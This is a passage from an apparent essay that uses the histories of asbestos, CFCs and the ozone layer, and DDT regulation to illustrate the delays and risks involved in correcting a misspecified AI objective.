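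The evidence on mesothelioma came from South Africa, where a local doctor, Sleggs, noticed several of these very rare tumors in patients near the asbestos mines and sent samples to a pathologist, Wagner. They traced the histories of 47 patients and found that all but two had earlier contact with asbestos. For some, the only contact was playing on waste dumps as children. The results, published in 1960, suggested that a few months of exposure could be enough to cause the disease.

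Asbestos is one of two examples that Coria, Kristiansson and Gustavsson (2026), in *How the uneven and sequential production of chemical knowledge shapes chemical regulation*, give of evidence that existed inside industry decades before independent research. In the United States, Irving Selikoff found asbestos disease in 15 of 17 patients from one factory. The company refused him access to its records, so he turned to the insulation workers' union. Of 392 insulation workers with at least 20 years' exposure, 339 had asbestosis. Their lung cancer rate was seven times normal, and several had mesothelioma. Selikoff's team later followed 17,800 members of the union from 1967 to 1979. *Mesothelioma mortality in asbestos workers* reports about four times as much lung cancer as expected among them, and 236 mesotheliomas up to the age of 80.

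In London, Molly Newhouse reviewed 76 mesothelioma cases from one hospital's records. More than half of the patients had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did. A third of the rest had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma.

### Dust limits in factories, asbestos everywhere else

The 1931 regulations probably helped the people they covered. In 1964, researchers studying the regulated parts of Turner Brothers' factory suggested that the special dangers of the work might have disappeared completely. It was too early to know, because too few people had worked only in the cleaner conditions for the 20 to 25 years that lung cancer takes to develop.

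Gee and Greenberg call this problem the "latency lacuna". Evidence about any year's exposure arrives decades later, and by then dust levels have usually fallen. Manufacturers can say the deaths reflect old conditions and present ones are safe, and nobody can refute them for another 20 to 40 years. Murray used this argument in 1906, and others repeated it for most of the century.

The rules also covered only part of the manufacturing process, and inspectors brought just two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. Meanwhile, builders, shipyard workers and insulation crews cut and sprayed asbestos with little protection. Selikoff found that insulation workers were at even greater risk than factory workers. The epidemiologist Julian Peto later called it a "stupid mistake" to concentrate research on factories.

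Britain updated the regulations in 1969 with a limit of 2 million fibers per cubic meter of factory air. The limit did not account for cancer, and Peto calculated that one worker in ten would still develop asbestosis. Britain had no comparable standard for the public until the late 1980s.

The original rules did not cover most of the people who died. The Health and Safety Executive's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026) identifies former building workers as the men most at risk. One study it cites attributed about 46 percent of mesotheliomas in men born in the 1940s to building work, including 17 percent to carpentry. Builders often used insulation board containing brown asbestos to protect buildings from fire. Among women, only about a third of the cases in the 2000s came from work with asbestos or living with an exposed worker. Asbestos in ordinary buildings probably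 contributed to the others.

The first asbestos rule looked successful but was incomplete, and the first revision of an AI objective carries the same risk. Officials identified a harm, wrote a rule within a year of the survey and saw conditions improve where they were measuring. But the rule addressed asbestosis in factories while asbestos use was spreading elsewhere, and officials did not yet know about the cancers.

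### What a count of deaths would have shown

A simple example shows how much a 35-year latency distorts the evidence. Suppose a country uses 1,000 tonnes of asbestos in 1921 and increases its use by 1,000 tonnes every year. Annual use reaches 60,000 tonnes in 1980, then stops completely (1980 is the year worldwide sales peaked, according to Taenzer in *Asbestos*). Suppose also that every 20 tonnes causes one death exactly 35 years later.

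| Year | Asbestos used (tonnes) | Deaths that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 35,000 | 0 |
| 1980 | 60,000 | 1,250 |
| 1981 | 0 | 1,300 |
| 2015 | 0 | 3,000 |
| 2016 | 0 | 0 |

Deaths peak in 2015, 35 years after asbestos use stops. An observer in 1980 who divided that year's use by that year's deaths would conclude that it took 48 tonnes of asbestos to cause a death, when the true figure is 20. The country eventually has 91,500 deaths, 82 percent of them after use stops. The European Environment Agency describes such delayed harms as "pipelines" of unstoppable consequences.

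The observer in 1955 is worse off, having seen 34 years of growing use and no deaths. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee depends on checking the state of the world often enough, but counting deaths every day would not have helped. An earlier warning required a measure that changes sooner, such as dust in the air or scarring on an X-ray, both of which Merewether and Price had used.

Actual latencies vary, and countries usually reduce asbestos use gradually, so real peaks are lower and broader. If use declines slowly before a ban, deaths peak about 35 years after the heaviest use, which may be less than 35 years after the ban. British deaths still fit the general pattern. Asbestos use in Britain was heaviest between 1950 and 1980, and mesothelioma deaths leveled off at around 2,500 a year in the 2010s, about ten times the number in the early 1970s. Better diagnosis may explain some of the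 increase.

### Lawsuits and bans

The delay also meant that companies earned profits long before they faced large claims. Turner Brothers' annual profits peaked at almost £9 million in 1965, when its compensation terms, such as £1 a week for the widow of a worker with asbestosis, had barely changed since the 1930s. In 1994 the company arranged to pay up to £1 billion in claims. In the United States, modern asbestos litigation began with *Borel v. Fibreboard*, an insulation worker's successful case in 1973. Johns Manville, the world's largest asbestos company, was still profitable when it filed for bankruptcy in 1982 to deal with such claims. Pollution claims from the United States, many of them over asbestos, almost brought down the Lloyd's insurance market in the early 1990s.

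The EPA tried to ban most asbestos products in 1989. Two years later, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit overturned most of the ban. At the time, the Toxic Substances Control Act required the EPA to choose the least burdensome rule that would adequately control a risk, and the judges held that the agency had not shown why less burdensome measures would fail. They also faulted its analysis of costs and of the dangers of substitutes. Congress removed the least-burdensome requirement in 2016.

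In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile asbestos, including brake parts, gaskets and filters for making chlorine, with deadlines ranging from months to years. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) reports that the agency began to reconsider the rule in 2025 but dropped the effort that July. Chemical industry associations had sued because they thought the ban too strict, and a steelworkers' union and several health groups had sued because they thought it too weak. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges. In *Texas Chemistry Council versus United States Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Engelhardt (2026) wrote that no challenger had proved the concrete injury needed for standing to sue.

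The rule therefore remains in force, but the court did not decide whether it was lawful, and another panel had struck down a similar EPA rule earlier in the year. Firefighters had cited data showing twice the usual rate of mesothelioma in their profession. Gelman reports that the judges dismissed their increased risk as conjecture. When a disease takes decades to appear, it is hard to meet a legal test that requires certain and imminent harm. The 2024 rule also does not cover the asbestos already in older buildings.

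Europe acted earlier. France banned all forms of asbestos in 1997 and Britain in 1999, and the European Union required every member state to follow by 2005. Canada, a major producer, challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization and lost in 2000 and again on appeal in 2001. The appeal judges held that a government could rely on a respected minority of scientists, and that nobody had shown that "controlled use" of asbestos worked. One Dutch estimate suggests that a ban in the Netherlands in 1965, instead of 1993, would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims.

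### Deaths today and the dates of the case

The Health and Safety Executive's *Asbestos-related disease statistics, Great Britain 2026* (2026) put British deaths from asbestos at around 5,000 a year. Mesothelioma killed 2,146 people in 2024, and asbestos-related lung cancer probably killed a similar number, although that estimate is uncertain. Another 503 death certificates mentioned asbestosis. Mesothelioma deaths have begun to fall, and the agency expects the decline to continue through the 2030s.

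Other countries are still exposing people to asbestos, which will cause more deaths in the coming decades. Mines worldwide produced 2 million tonnes of asbestos in 1998 and were still producing more than a million tonnes a year in the early 2020s, mostly in Russia, Kazakhstan, China and Brazil.

In Britain, the recognition delay for asbestosis was 32 years, from 1898 to 1930, and the decision delay was one year. The phase-out then took 68 years. The complete ban came in 1999, 35 years after most experts accepted the link with mesothelioma in 1964.

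| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| First large-scale use | 1879 |
| First credible warning | 1898 |
| Accepted evidence of harm | Asbestosis 1930; lung cancer 1955; mesothelioma 1964 |
| First binding rule | 1931, for dust in factories |
| Near-complete end of use | Britain 1999; European Union 2005; United States under way since 2024; worldwide not yet |
| Recovery | Scarred lungs: none; British deaths: still about 5,000 a year, 25 years after the ban |

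## CFCs and the ozone layer, the quickest of the large corrections

In 1974, chemists published a prediction that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer. No one had yet observed this damage, whereas British officials had hundreds of workers' lungs examined before they wrote the first asbestos rules. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and governments agreed on a treaty in 1987. Even so, the ozone layer over Antarctica will probably not recover until the 2060s.

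### A refrigerant chosen for its stability

Household refrigerators of the 1920s ran on ammonia, sulfur dioxide or methyl chloride, and a leak could kill people in their sleep. General Motors, which owned the refrigerator maker Frigidaire, gave the problem to Thomas Midgley, the chemist behind leaded gasoline. In 1928 his team settled on a compound now called CFC-12. It boils at about −30°C, does not burn and is almost harmless to breathe. Midgley demonstrated the last two properties in 1930 by inhaling some and blowing out a candle with it. GM and DuPont set up a joint company to make it. Manufacturers later used CFCs in spray cans, air conditioners and insulating foam, and to clean electronic parts.

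Midgley's team wanted a gas that cooled well and did not hurt anyone in the room, and they found one. They had little reason to think about ozone, because scientists were only beginning to explain how the ozone layer forms and no instrument could detect traces of CFCs in open air. This omission was different in kind from the one in the case of lead, where a chemist named the danger before the first sale, because nobody gave a credible warning about CFCs for more than forty years.

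In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock took a very sensitive detector he had designed on a voyage across the Atlantic and found CFC-11 in the air throughout. He wrote in 1973 that CFCs posed "no conceivable hazard".

### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone is a molecule of three oxygen atoms. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, 15 to 30 kilometers up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. CFCs destroy it in four steps:

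1. CFCs do not dissolve in rain or react with other gases near the ground, so over several years the winds carry them up into the stratosphere. The stability that made them safe indoors is what gets them there.
2. High in the stratosphere, strong ultraviolet light splits a chlorine atom (Cl) off the molecule.
3. The chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a free oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

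The chlorine atom can then repeat the process from the third step, destroying many thousands of ozone molecules before it forms a more stable compound such as hydrogen chloride. Bromine from halons, a family of fire-extinguishing gases, does similar damage.

The process is much faster over Antarctica. NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, explains that a ring of winter winds called the polar vortex traps very cold air there, and clouds form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles turn the stable chlorine compounds into chlorine gas, which spring sunlight splits into atoms. Chlorine monoxide is then so plentiful that it reacts with itself, so the cycle no longer needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce at that height. Within weeks, the cycle can remove nearly all the ozone from a layer several kilometers thick.

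### The 1974 prediction and the spray-can bans

Atmospheric chemists were worried about ozone before anyone suspected CFCs. IGSD's *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021), an account by an environmental advocacy institute, begins with warnings from Paul Crutzen and others in the early 1970s that nitrogen from human activities could reach the stratosphere and destroy ozone. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, at the University of California, Irvine, asked where the CFCs that Lovelock had detected would eventually go. They found nothing that would remove the gases in the lower atmosphere, worked out what would happen to them higher up, and published the chlorine cycle in *Nature* in June 1974.

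They had no measurements showing a loss of ozone, and estimates of the future loss kept changing as laboratories revised their measurements of reaction rates. In 1976, the US National Academy of Sciences estimated an eventual loss of about 7 percent. Its estimate rose to about 16 percent in 1979 and fell to 2 to 4 percent in 1984.

Many American consumers stopped buying spray cans, which accounted for about half of the country's CFC use, before the estimates had settled. Oregon passed a ban in 1975, and the same year the manufacturer S. C. Johnson announced it would stop using CFCs. The federal ban on non-essential sprays took effect in 1978, and Sweden, Canada and Norway adopted similar rules. The European Community, whose producers had more to lose from a ban, asked for a 30 percent cut in spray-can use and a cap on production capacity set well above actual output.

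DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, told Congress in 1974 that it would stop production if credible evidence showed a threat to health. It then argued for years that the evidence amounted to only a theory. Around 1980 it largely stopped looking for substitutes, while CFC users and producers formed an alliance to oppose further rules. CFCs had been easiest to replace in spray cans. Their use in refrigeration, foam and solvents kept growing, and by the mid-1980s world production was rising again.

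### The hole and the treaty

In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40 percent since the 1960s, a loss no model had predicted. They relied on a ground instrument that had been measuring since 1957. A NASA satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units (the standard measure of ozone overhead) as probable errors, and NASA's scientists were still checking them.

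Two months earlier, governments had signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on ozone but set no limits. DuPont announced its support for international limits in 1986. On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It froze consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from 1989 and required a 50 percent cut by the late 1990s. Poorer countries with low consumption had ten more years to comply.

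When the delegates signed, laboratory work had established that chlorine destroys ozone, air samples showed CFCs accumulating, and scientists had observed the Antarctic hole. They still disagreed about its cause, with some blaming changes in the winds and others the cycle of solar activity. The negotiators deliberately set the hole aside and based their arguments on longer-term global forecasts. No one had shown a clear loss of ozone outside Antarctica or an increase in skin cancer from CFCs.

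Research aircraft flying from Chile into the ozone hole in August and September 1987 found that ozone dropped sharply exactly where chlorine monoxide rose. In March 1988, DuPont's chairman wrote to senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. Later that month, an international panel led by NASA reported ozone losses over the northern mid-latitudes as well. Less than two weeks after the panel reported, DuPont said it would end CFC production.

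The 1987 cuts were too small to stop chlorine from building up. About one percent of a gas with an atmospheric lifetime of 100 years breaks down each year. If the air holds 8 million tonnes of the gas and factories release 400,000 tonnes a year, roughly the figures for CFC-12 in the mid-1980s, natural processes remove only 80,000 tonnes a year. Halving emissions to 200,000 tonnes would still let the total grow by 120,000 tonnes a year, and holding it steady would require an 80 percent cut. Even if emissions stopped altogether, half of the gas would still be in the air about 70 years later.

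### Built-in revision

The Montreal Protocol worked because its drafters expected to revise it. At least every four years, panels of scientists, engineers and economists must report on the state of the ozone layer and the available substitutes. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) involves hundreds of experts. NOAA's timetable called for second drafts by 31 January, outside review in late April, and acceptance of every cited paper by 1 June. The panel met in Geneva in July to review the summary for governments, and the full report is due at the end of 2026.

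Governments can act on these reports in two ways. Adding a new group of chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Changing the schedule for chemicals already on the list requires only an adjustment. The parties try to agree on adjustments by consensus. If they can't, they can vote by a two-thirds majority, which since 1990 must include majorities of both the richer and the poorer countries. An adjustment binds every party six months after formal notice, including any that voted against it, without new ratification.

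The parties used this power almost at once. In 1990 they replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out of CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for richer countries to 1996. The first objective was wrong by a wide margin, and the parties corrected it twice in five years, which is close to the correction at intervals in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

Two other provisions got countries to join and stay. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later stop selling to them, so a country that stayed outside would lose both suppliers and customers. Since the early 1990s, a Multilateral Fund has also paid poorer countries the extra cost of switching. The Ozone Secretariat reports that the parties, meeting in Kigali in November 2026, agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million in unspent money carried over. Every country has now joined,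 and together they have phased out 99.5 percent of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty controls.

### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

By 2010 CFC production for ordinary uses was supposed to have ended everywhere, and governments reported almost none. In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of NOAA announced that the amount of CFC-11 in the air had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as before. Old foam and refrigerators leak the gas, but the team could not explain the change by such leaks. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, and concluded that someone was probably making CFC-11 again.

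Differences between the hemispheres and between monitoring stations pointed to eastern Asia. That summer, investigators from an environmental group reported that Chinese foam makers had openly told them they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper. In 2019, a second team used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 percent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly to two provinces. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted some producers, and by 2019 global emissions were back near their earlier level.

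The violation lasted about six years before anyone published evidence of it, and largely ended about a year later. The evidence came from air measurements, after national reports under the treaty had shown nothing wrong. Detection also depended partly on luck, because the Asian monitoring stations were downwind of the factories and much of the world has no station nearby.

That weakness remains. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a warning by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing. At the November meeting, the parties discussed new stations, particularly in the global South, but could not agree on how host countries would run them. They now also have to explain why the air contains more HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, than countries' reports account for.

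### How far the ozone layer has recovered

WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* gives the 2022 assessment's forecast that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have declined by about a third since 2000, relative to their levels before the hole appeared.

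The ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, with a peak ozone deficit 27 percent below the average for 1990 to 2010. But the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex and cites an estimate that the hole would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometers larger with the chemical levels of 2000. In an interview for *The hole in the ozone layer is healing* (Kovac, 2026), atmospheric chemist Suzanne Paulson cautions that the healing has been slower than scientists predicted.

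In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025) set out to separate the treaty's effect from that of the weather. They used climate models to predict how falling levels of ozone-depleting substances should change ozone at each altitude and in each month, then looked for this "fingerprint" in satellite records since 2005. By 2018, about three decades after the treaty was signed, the match was strong enough for them to attribute the recovery mainly to those falling levels with 95 percent confidence.

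Estimates of what the treaty prevented depend on assumptions about a world without it. In 2009 a NASA team led by Paul Newman simulated CFC production growing by 3 percent a year without limits. In the model, two-thirds of the world's ozone had disappeared by 2065, and five minutes of summer sun in Washington burned skin. Production would probably have stopped growing sooner as the damage became obvious, so the simulation is better read as a warning about the direction of change than as a forecast.

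Some harm did occur. In 2001, the European Environment Agency expected the thinner ozone layer to cause thousands of extra skin cancers over the following fifty years.

The main present threat from the controlled chemicals comes from the treaty's exemption for feedstocks, the ozone-depleting substances that factories use up in making other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent would escape and that production would decline. Instead, feedstock use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) put the typical loss at 3.6 percent of production. Emissions are therefore about 19 times what they would be at the 2000 level of use and the assumed loss rate. Reimann and colleagues estimate that this could delay the ozone layer's recovery at mid-latitudes by 7 years, with a range of 6 to 11.

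Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) puts the new recovery date at about 2073. That is 33 years after WMO's date of 2040 for most of the world, so a seven-year delay cannot explain the difference. The later date probably refers to the amount of chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere, which takes longer to return to its 1980 level than ozone does.

### HFCs and the Kigali Amendment

The first replacements for CFCs were mostly HCFCs, which contain chlorine but largely break down before reaching the stratosphere. The next replacements, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), contain no chlorine and do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are strong greenhouse gases. A kilogram of HFC-134a, common in car air conditioners, warms the climate about 1,400 times as much as a kilogram of carbon dioxide over a century.

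This is a partial case of regrettable substitution, the replacement of a banned substance with a close relative that proves harmful too. It is partial because HFCs did solve the problem they were meant to solve, and CFC-12 warms the climate several times more per kilogram than HFC-134a. Still, the danger was foreseeable. IGSD's *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* reports that the climate scientist Veerabhadran Ramanathan warned in 1975 that CFCs were powerful greenhouse gases. The treaty's schedules concerned ozone and did not address the warming caused by the substitutes until 2016.

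By then HFC use was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year, fast enough to double in five to seven years. On 15 October 2016, after seven years of negotiation, the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which brought HFCs under a treaty written to protect ozone. Under the schedule in the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026), richer countries must cut production and consumption by 85 percent by 2036. Most poorer countries have until 2045 to cut theirs by 80 percent, and a smaller group has until 2047 to cut theirs by 85 percent.

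World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The Secretariat projects that the schedule will avoid emissions of more than 80 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2050. According to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), the 2022 assessment put the warming avoided by 2100 at 0.3 to 0.5°C. Because HFCs were new to the treaty, the parties could not use the adjustment procedure and had to adopt an amendment. Ten years later, 23 of the 198 parties have yet to ratify it.

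### Why this correction was quicker

Historians often point to the small number of producers to explain why CFCs were phased out quickly. About twenty companies made nearly all CFCs, so governments had few firms to negotiate with, and the largest could expect to sell the replacements. But even fewer companies made lead additives for gasoline, and DuPont was among them. Having few producers can also make it easier for an industry to organize resistance.

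The availability of substitutes is also only part of the explanation. Spray cans worked well with cheap hydrocarbon gases, which helps explain why those bans came first. But in 1987 there was no good replacement on the market for the CFCs in refrigerators. DuPont had shelved its research when regulation looked unlikely and resumed it when that changed, so the treaty and the substitutes each helped bring about the other. In the lead case, ethanol was available from the beginning, but GM passed it over.

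The ozone hole helped the public picture the problem in a way that a table of reaction rates could not. Its influence on policy is easier to see after the 1987 negotiations, when aircraft results had tied it to chlorine and governments moved from a 50 percent cut to a complete ban. The negotiators themselves had avoided relying on it, and it cannot explain the spray-can bans, which came seven years before the hole was reported. In *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, Farman credited "good fortune rather than good judgement" for the prospect of an end to the problem.

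The people at risk also included those who made the decisions. Ultraviolet light causes most skin cancer in pale-skinned people, many of whom live in the rich countries that produced CFCs. President Reagan had growths removed from his nose in 1985 and 1987. Asbestos workers and children on busy streets had much less influence over the rules that protected them. The EPA calculated in 1988 that limits like those in the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than a trillion dollars in benefits, even if no other country took part. Most of the benefits would come from avoided cancer deaths over more than a century. The total depends on how one values lives in the distant future, but the benefits would exceed the costs even if the estimate were far too high.

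That difference in interests probably explains more than the other factors do, although one case isn't enough to separate their effects. The European Environment Agency's comparison of fourteen hazards supports this explanation, since the agency judged a lack of political will even more important to delay than a lack of trusted information. Scientists studying CFCs also had a technical advantage over investigators of asbestos cancers, who had to wait for people to die. Molina and Rowland could predict harm from a mechanism, and an instrument at Halley Bay had been recording ozone for 28 years.

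How quick the response was also depends on whether one measures to the American spray-can ban or to the treaty. IGSD describes an "immediate global response" to the 1974 warning, while Mégie (2006) stresses that international regulation did not come until the mid-1980s and suggests comparing what happened with a precautionary alternative. CFCs made between the warning and the treaty are still in the air.

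### The dates of the case

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| First use | About 1930 |
| First credible warning | June 1974 |
| Accepted evidence of harm | Late 1987 to March 1988 |
| First binding rule | 1978, for spray cans in the United States; treaty signed 1987, in force 1989 |
| Near-complete end of use | Richer countries 1996; worldwide 2010 |
| Recovery | Expected around 2040 for most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic |

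The recognition delay was about 14 years. The decision delay was minus 10 years if measured to the American spray-can ban, which came before recognition, or close to zero if measured to the treaty. The phase-out took 18 years in richer countries and 32 worldwide, counting from that ban, or 7 and 21 counting from the treaty's entry into force. The ozone layer will take 30 to 56 years after 2010 to recover. The first binding rule came 4 years after the first warning, compared with 51 years for leaded gasoline and 33 for asbestos in Britain.

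## DDT, PCBs and the treaty on persistent organic pollutants

CFCs reached the ozone layer because almost nothing near the ground breaks them down. The insecticide DDT and the PCBs (polychlorinated biphenyls, which are oily industrial chemicals) are also very stable, but they dissolve in fat, so they end up in animals. Both are persistent organic pollutants, which Chasek (2025), in *Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants*, defines as chemicals that remain intact for many years, spread around the world, build up in living things and harm people and wildlife. The United States stopped DDT use on nearly all crops at the end of 1972, and several birds of prey recovered. PCBs have been harder to deal with because millions of tonnes of old equipment and waste still contain them.

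### How a trace in water becomes a dose in a bird

Persistence is how slowly a substance breaks down, usually stated as a half-life, the time it takes for half of it to disappear. Suppose a farmer sprays one kilogram of a pesticide on a field every year. If its half-life in soil is a month, almost nothing is left by the next spraying. If its half-life is ten years, 93 percent is left, and over the decades the amount in the soil climbs toward 15 kilograms. Twenty years after the farmer stops spraying, the field still holds nearly 4 kilograms.

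Bioaccumulation happens when an animal takes in a substance faster than it can get rid of it. For example, a one-kilogram fish might eat 20 grams of food a day that contains 1 milligram of pollutant per kilogram. If the fish absorbs half of this pollutant, it gains 0.01 milligrams a day. If it loses 0.1 percent of its stored pollutant each day, the amount stops rising at 10 milligrams, where the daily loss equals the daily gain. The fish is then ten times as contaminated as its food. If the fish excreted 10 percent a day instead, the amount would level off at 0.1 milligrams, and the fish would be a tenth as contaminated as its food.

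When a predator eats many such fish, the concentration rises again. Biologists call this repeated increase biomagnification. At the bottom of the chain, small organisms absorb the chemical directly from the water. *What do we know about the production and release of persistent organic* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) measures this kind of uptake in fish with the bioconcentration factor, which is the concentration in the animal divided by the concentration in the water, excluding uptake from food. The table uses a factor of 10,000 for plankton and multiplies by ten at each later step.

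| Level | Concentration (mg per kg) | Multiple of the level below |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.000001 | |
| Plankton | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| Small fish | 0.1 | 10 |
| Large fish | 1 | 10 |
| Fish-eating bird | 10 | 10 |

The bird ends up with ten million times the concentration in the water. Real multiples vary widely with the chemical, the species and the animal's age, but a regulator who tested only the water would face the same problem. In this example, they would find one part per trillion and see little reason to act. Correcting the objective at intervals works in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model because the person sees every attribute of the world. Here, the regulator would have to know in advance to test the birds.

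### From typhus to cotton

A chemist first made DDT in 1874, but nobody knew that it killed insects until 1939, when Paul Müller of the Swiss company Geigy tested it. In the winter of 1943–44, Allied health teams dusted more than a million people in Naples with DDT to kill lice, and stopped a typhus epidemic. Armies also used it against the mosquitoes that spread malaria. Müller won a Nobel Prize in 1948.

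American farmers and householders could buy DDT starting in 1945. It appealed to them because it was cheap, killed many kinds of insects and persisted for months. According to the EPA's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975), Americans used about 1.35 billion pounds over three decades. Annual use peaked at 80 million pounds in 1959, and by the early 1970s more than 80 percent of the remaining use was on cotton. Farmers were optimizing for yield at low cost, and that objective did not account for other life in or near the fields.

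The first warnings about DDT came when it went on sale to civilians. Biologists at the US Fish and Wildlife Service reported in 1945 and 1946 that spraying it could kill fish, crabs and birds, and advised people to use as little as possible. Government pharmacologists who fed DDT to animals found that it collected in their fat and passed into their milk. DDT-resistant house flies had appeared in Europe by 1947.

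Some federal agencies cut back their use of DDT long before the ban. In 1957 the Forest Service stopped spraying it on strips of land along lakes and streams. The Department of Agriculture reduced the area it sprayed from 4.9 million acres in 1957 to just over 100,000 in 1967. The EPA attributes the national decline in DDT use after 1959 to resistant insects, better alternatives, public concern and government restrictions, without ranking them. At least the first two would have reduced sales even without concern for wildlife.

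### *Silent Spring*

Rachel Carson, a marine biologist, brought the evidence to the public in *Silent Spring* in 1962. One of her cases was Clear Lake in California, where officials had treated the water with about 0.02 parts per million of DDD, a close relative of DDT, to kill gnats. Western grebes, which eat fish, began to die, and their fat contained 1,600 parts per million, about 80,000 times the original dose in the water. The ratio for the whole bird would be smaller, since fat holds far more of the chemical than other tissue does. More than a thousand pairs had nested at the lake before the first treatment, and about 30 pairs remained in 1960.

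Carson objected to careless mass spraying but did not ask for an end to all insecticides. President Kennedy's science advisers reported on the subject in May 1963, nine years before the federal ban on DDT. Three more government committees had reported by the end of 1969, and all four recommended phasing out DDT over a limited period.

### Eggshells in museum drawers

Peregrine falcons disappeared from much of the northern hemisphere in the 1950s and 1960s. Peakall (1993), one of the scientists who investigated the crash, recounts it in *DDE-induced eggshell thinning*. The British biologist Derek Ratcliffe kept finding broken eggs in peregrine nests and wondered whether the shells had changed. Museums held peregrine eggs collected since the early nineteenth century, so he could compare old shells with new ones. To do so without breaking them, he divided the weight of each shell by its length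 times its breadth.

According to *How Museums Saved The Peregrine Falcon* (2017), Ratcliffe reported in 1967 that his index had averaged a steady 1.82 for more than 125 years, then fallen to 1.53 after 1947, a loss of 16 percent. Patuxent Research Notes' *DDE and birds of prey* describes a larger drop, from about 2 to 1.5, but those are rough values for the scattered points on his graph. The baseline existed only because people had been collecting it for another purpose, as with the ozone record at Halley Bay.

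In the United States, Hickey and Anderson (1968), in *Chlorinated hydrocarbons and eggshell changes in raptorial and fish-eating birds*, found that the eggshells of three declining species of birds of prey had also thinned from 1947 onward, by 19 percent or more. Among the herring gull eggs they compared from five states, those with more residue of DDT and related chemicals had thinner shells.

The matching dates could have been a coincidence, because much besides insecticide use changed after the war, but three further kinds of evidence made that unlikely. First, shell thinning differed between birds with different exposure. Cade, Lincer and colleagues (1971), in *DDE Residues and Eggshell Changes in Alaskan Falcons and Hawks*, measured thinning of 21.7 percent in peregrines from the Alaskan tundra, 16.8 percent in those from the northern forest and 7.5 percent in those from the Aleutian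 Islands. Gyrfalcons, which live in Alaska all year, showed none. Second, researchers at the Patuxent Wildlife Research Center in Maryland had already fed small amounts of DDT to some ducks and kestrels but not to others, and the birds that ate it laid thinner-shelled eggs. Third, *DDE-induced eggshell-thinning in the American kestrel* compared captive kestrels with wild ones near Ithaca, New York, whose shells were 10 percent thinner than before DDT. For a given amount of DDE, the long-lasting compound that DDT turns into inside an animal, the shells thinned equally in both groups.

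Not every bird species reacted this way. Stickel and Rhodes (1970), in *The thin eggshell problem*, reported that quail fed DDT laid fewer eggs, with thinner shells, but that the share that hatched did not change significantly. A safety test on quail alone could therefore have missed much of the danger to falcons. Researchers also disagreed about how much of the British crash DDT caused, because in the mid-1950s farmers began using dieldrin, a more poisonous insecticide that killed adult birds outright. Shells had started to thin about eight years earlier, so dieldrin can explain part of the fall in numbers but not the initial thinning.

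### The hearings and the order of 1972

Between 1967 and 1970 the Department of Agriculture canceled its approval of DDT for many uses, including use against house flies and on about 50 food crops. The Environmental Defense Fund, a group founded by scientists and a lawyer who opposed DDT, sued to end the rest. Under a court order, the new EPA began canceling all remaining approvals in January 1971. Companies could keep selling DDT while they appealed, and 31 of them asked for a hearing. The hearing ran from August 1971 to March 1972, with 125 expert witnesses and 9,312 pages of transcript.

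The hearing examiner, Edmund Sweeney, recommended keeping the essential uses of DDT. The EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, overruled him on 14 June 1972 and ended nearly all use on crops from 31 December. In the published opinion (EPA, 1972), he called DDT an "uncontrollable, durable chemical" once dispersed, and noted that researchers had found it in whales far from any sprayed land. He also relied on tumors in mice, which most cancer researchers at the hearing took as a warning for people. He thought the long-term effects on humans might never be known, and judged the risk too great when farmers had other ways to protect cotton.

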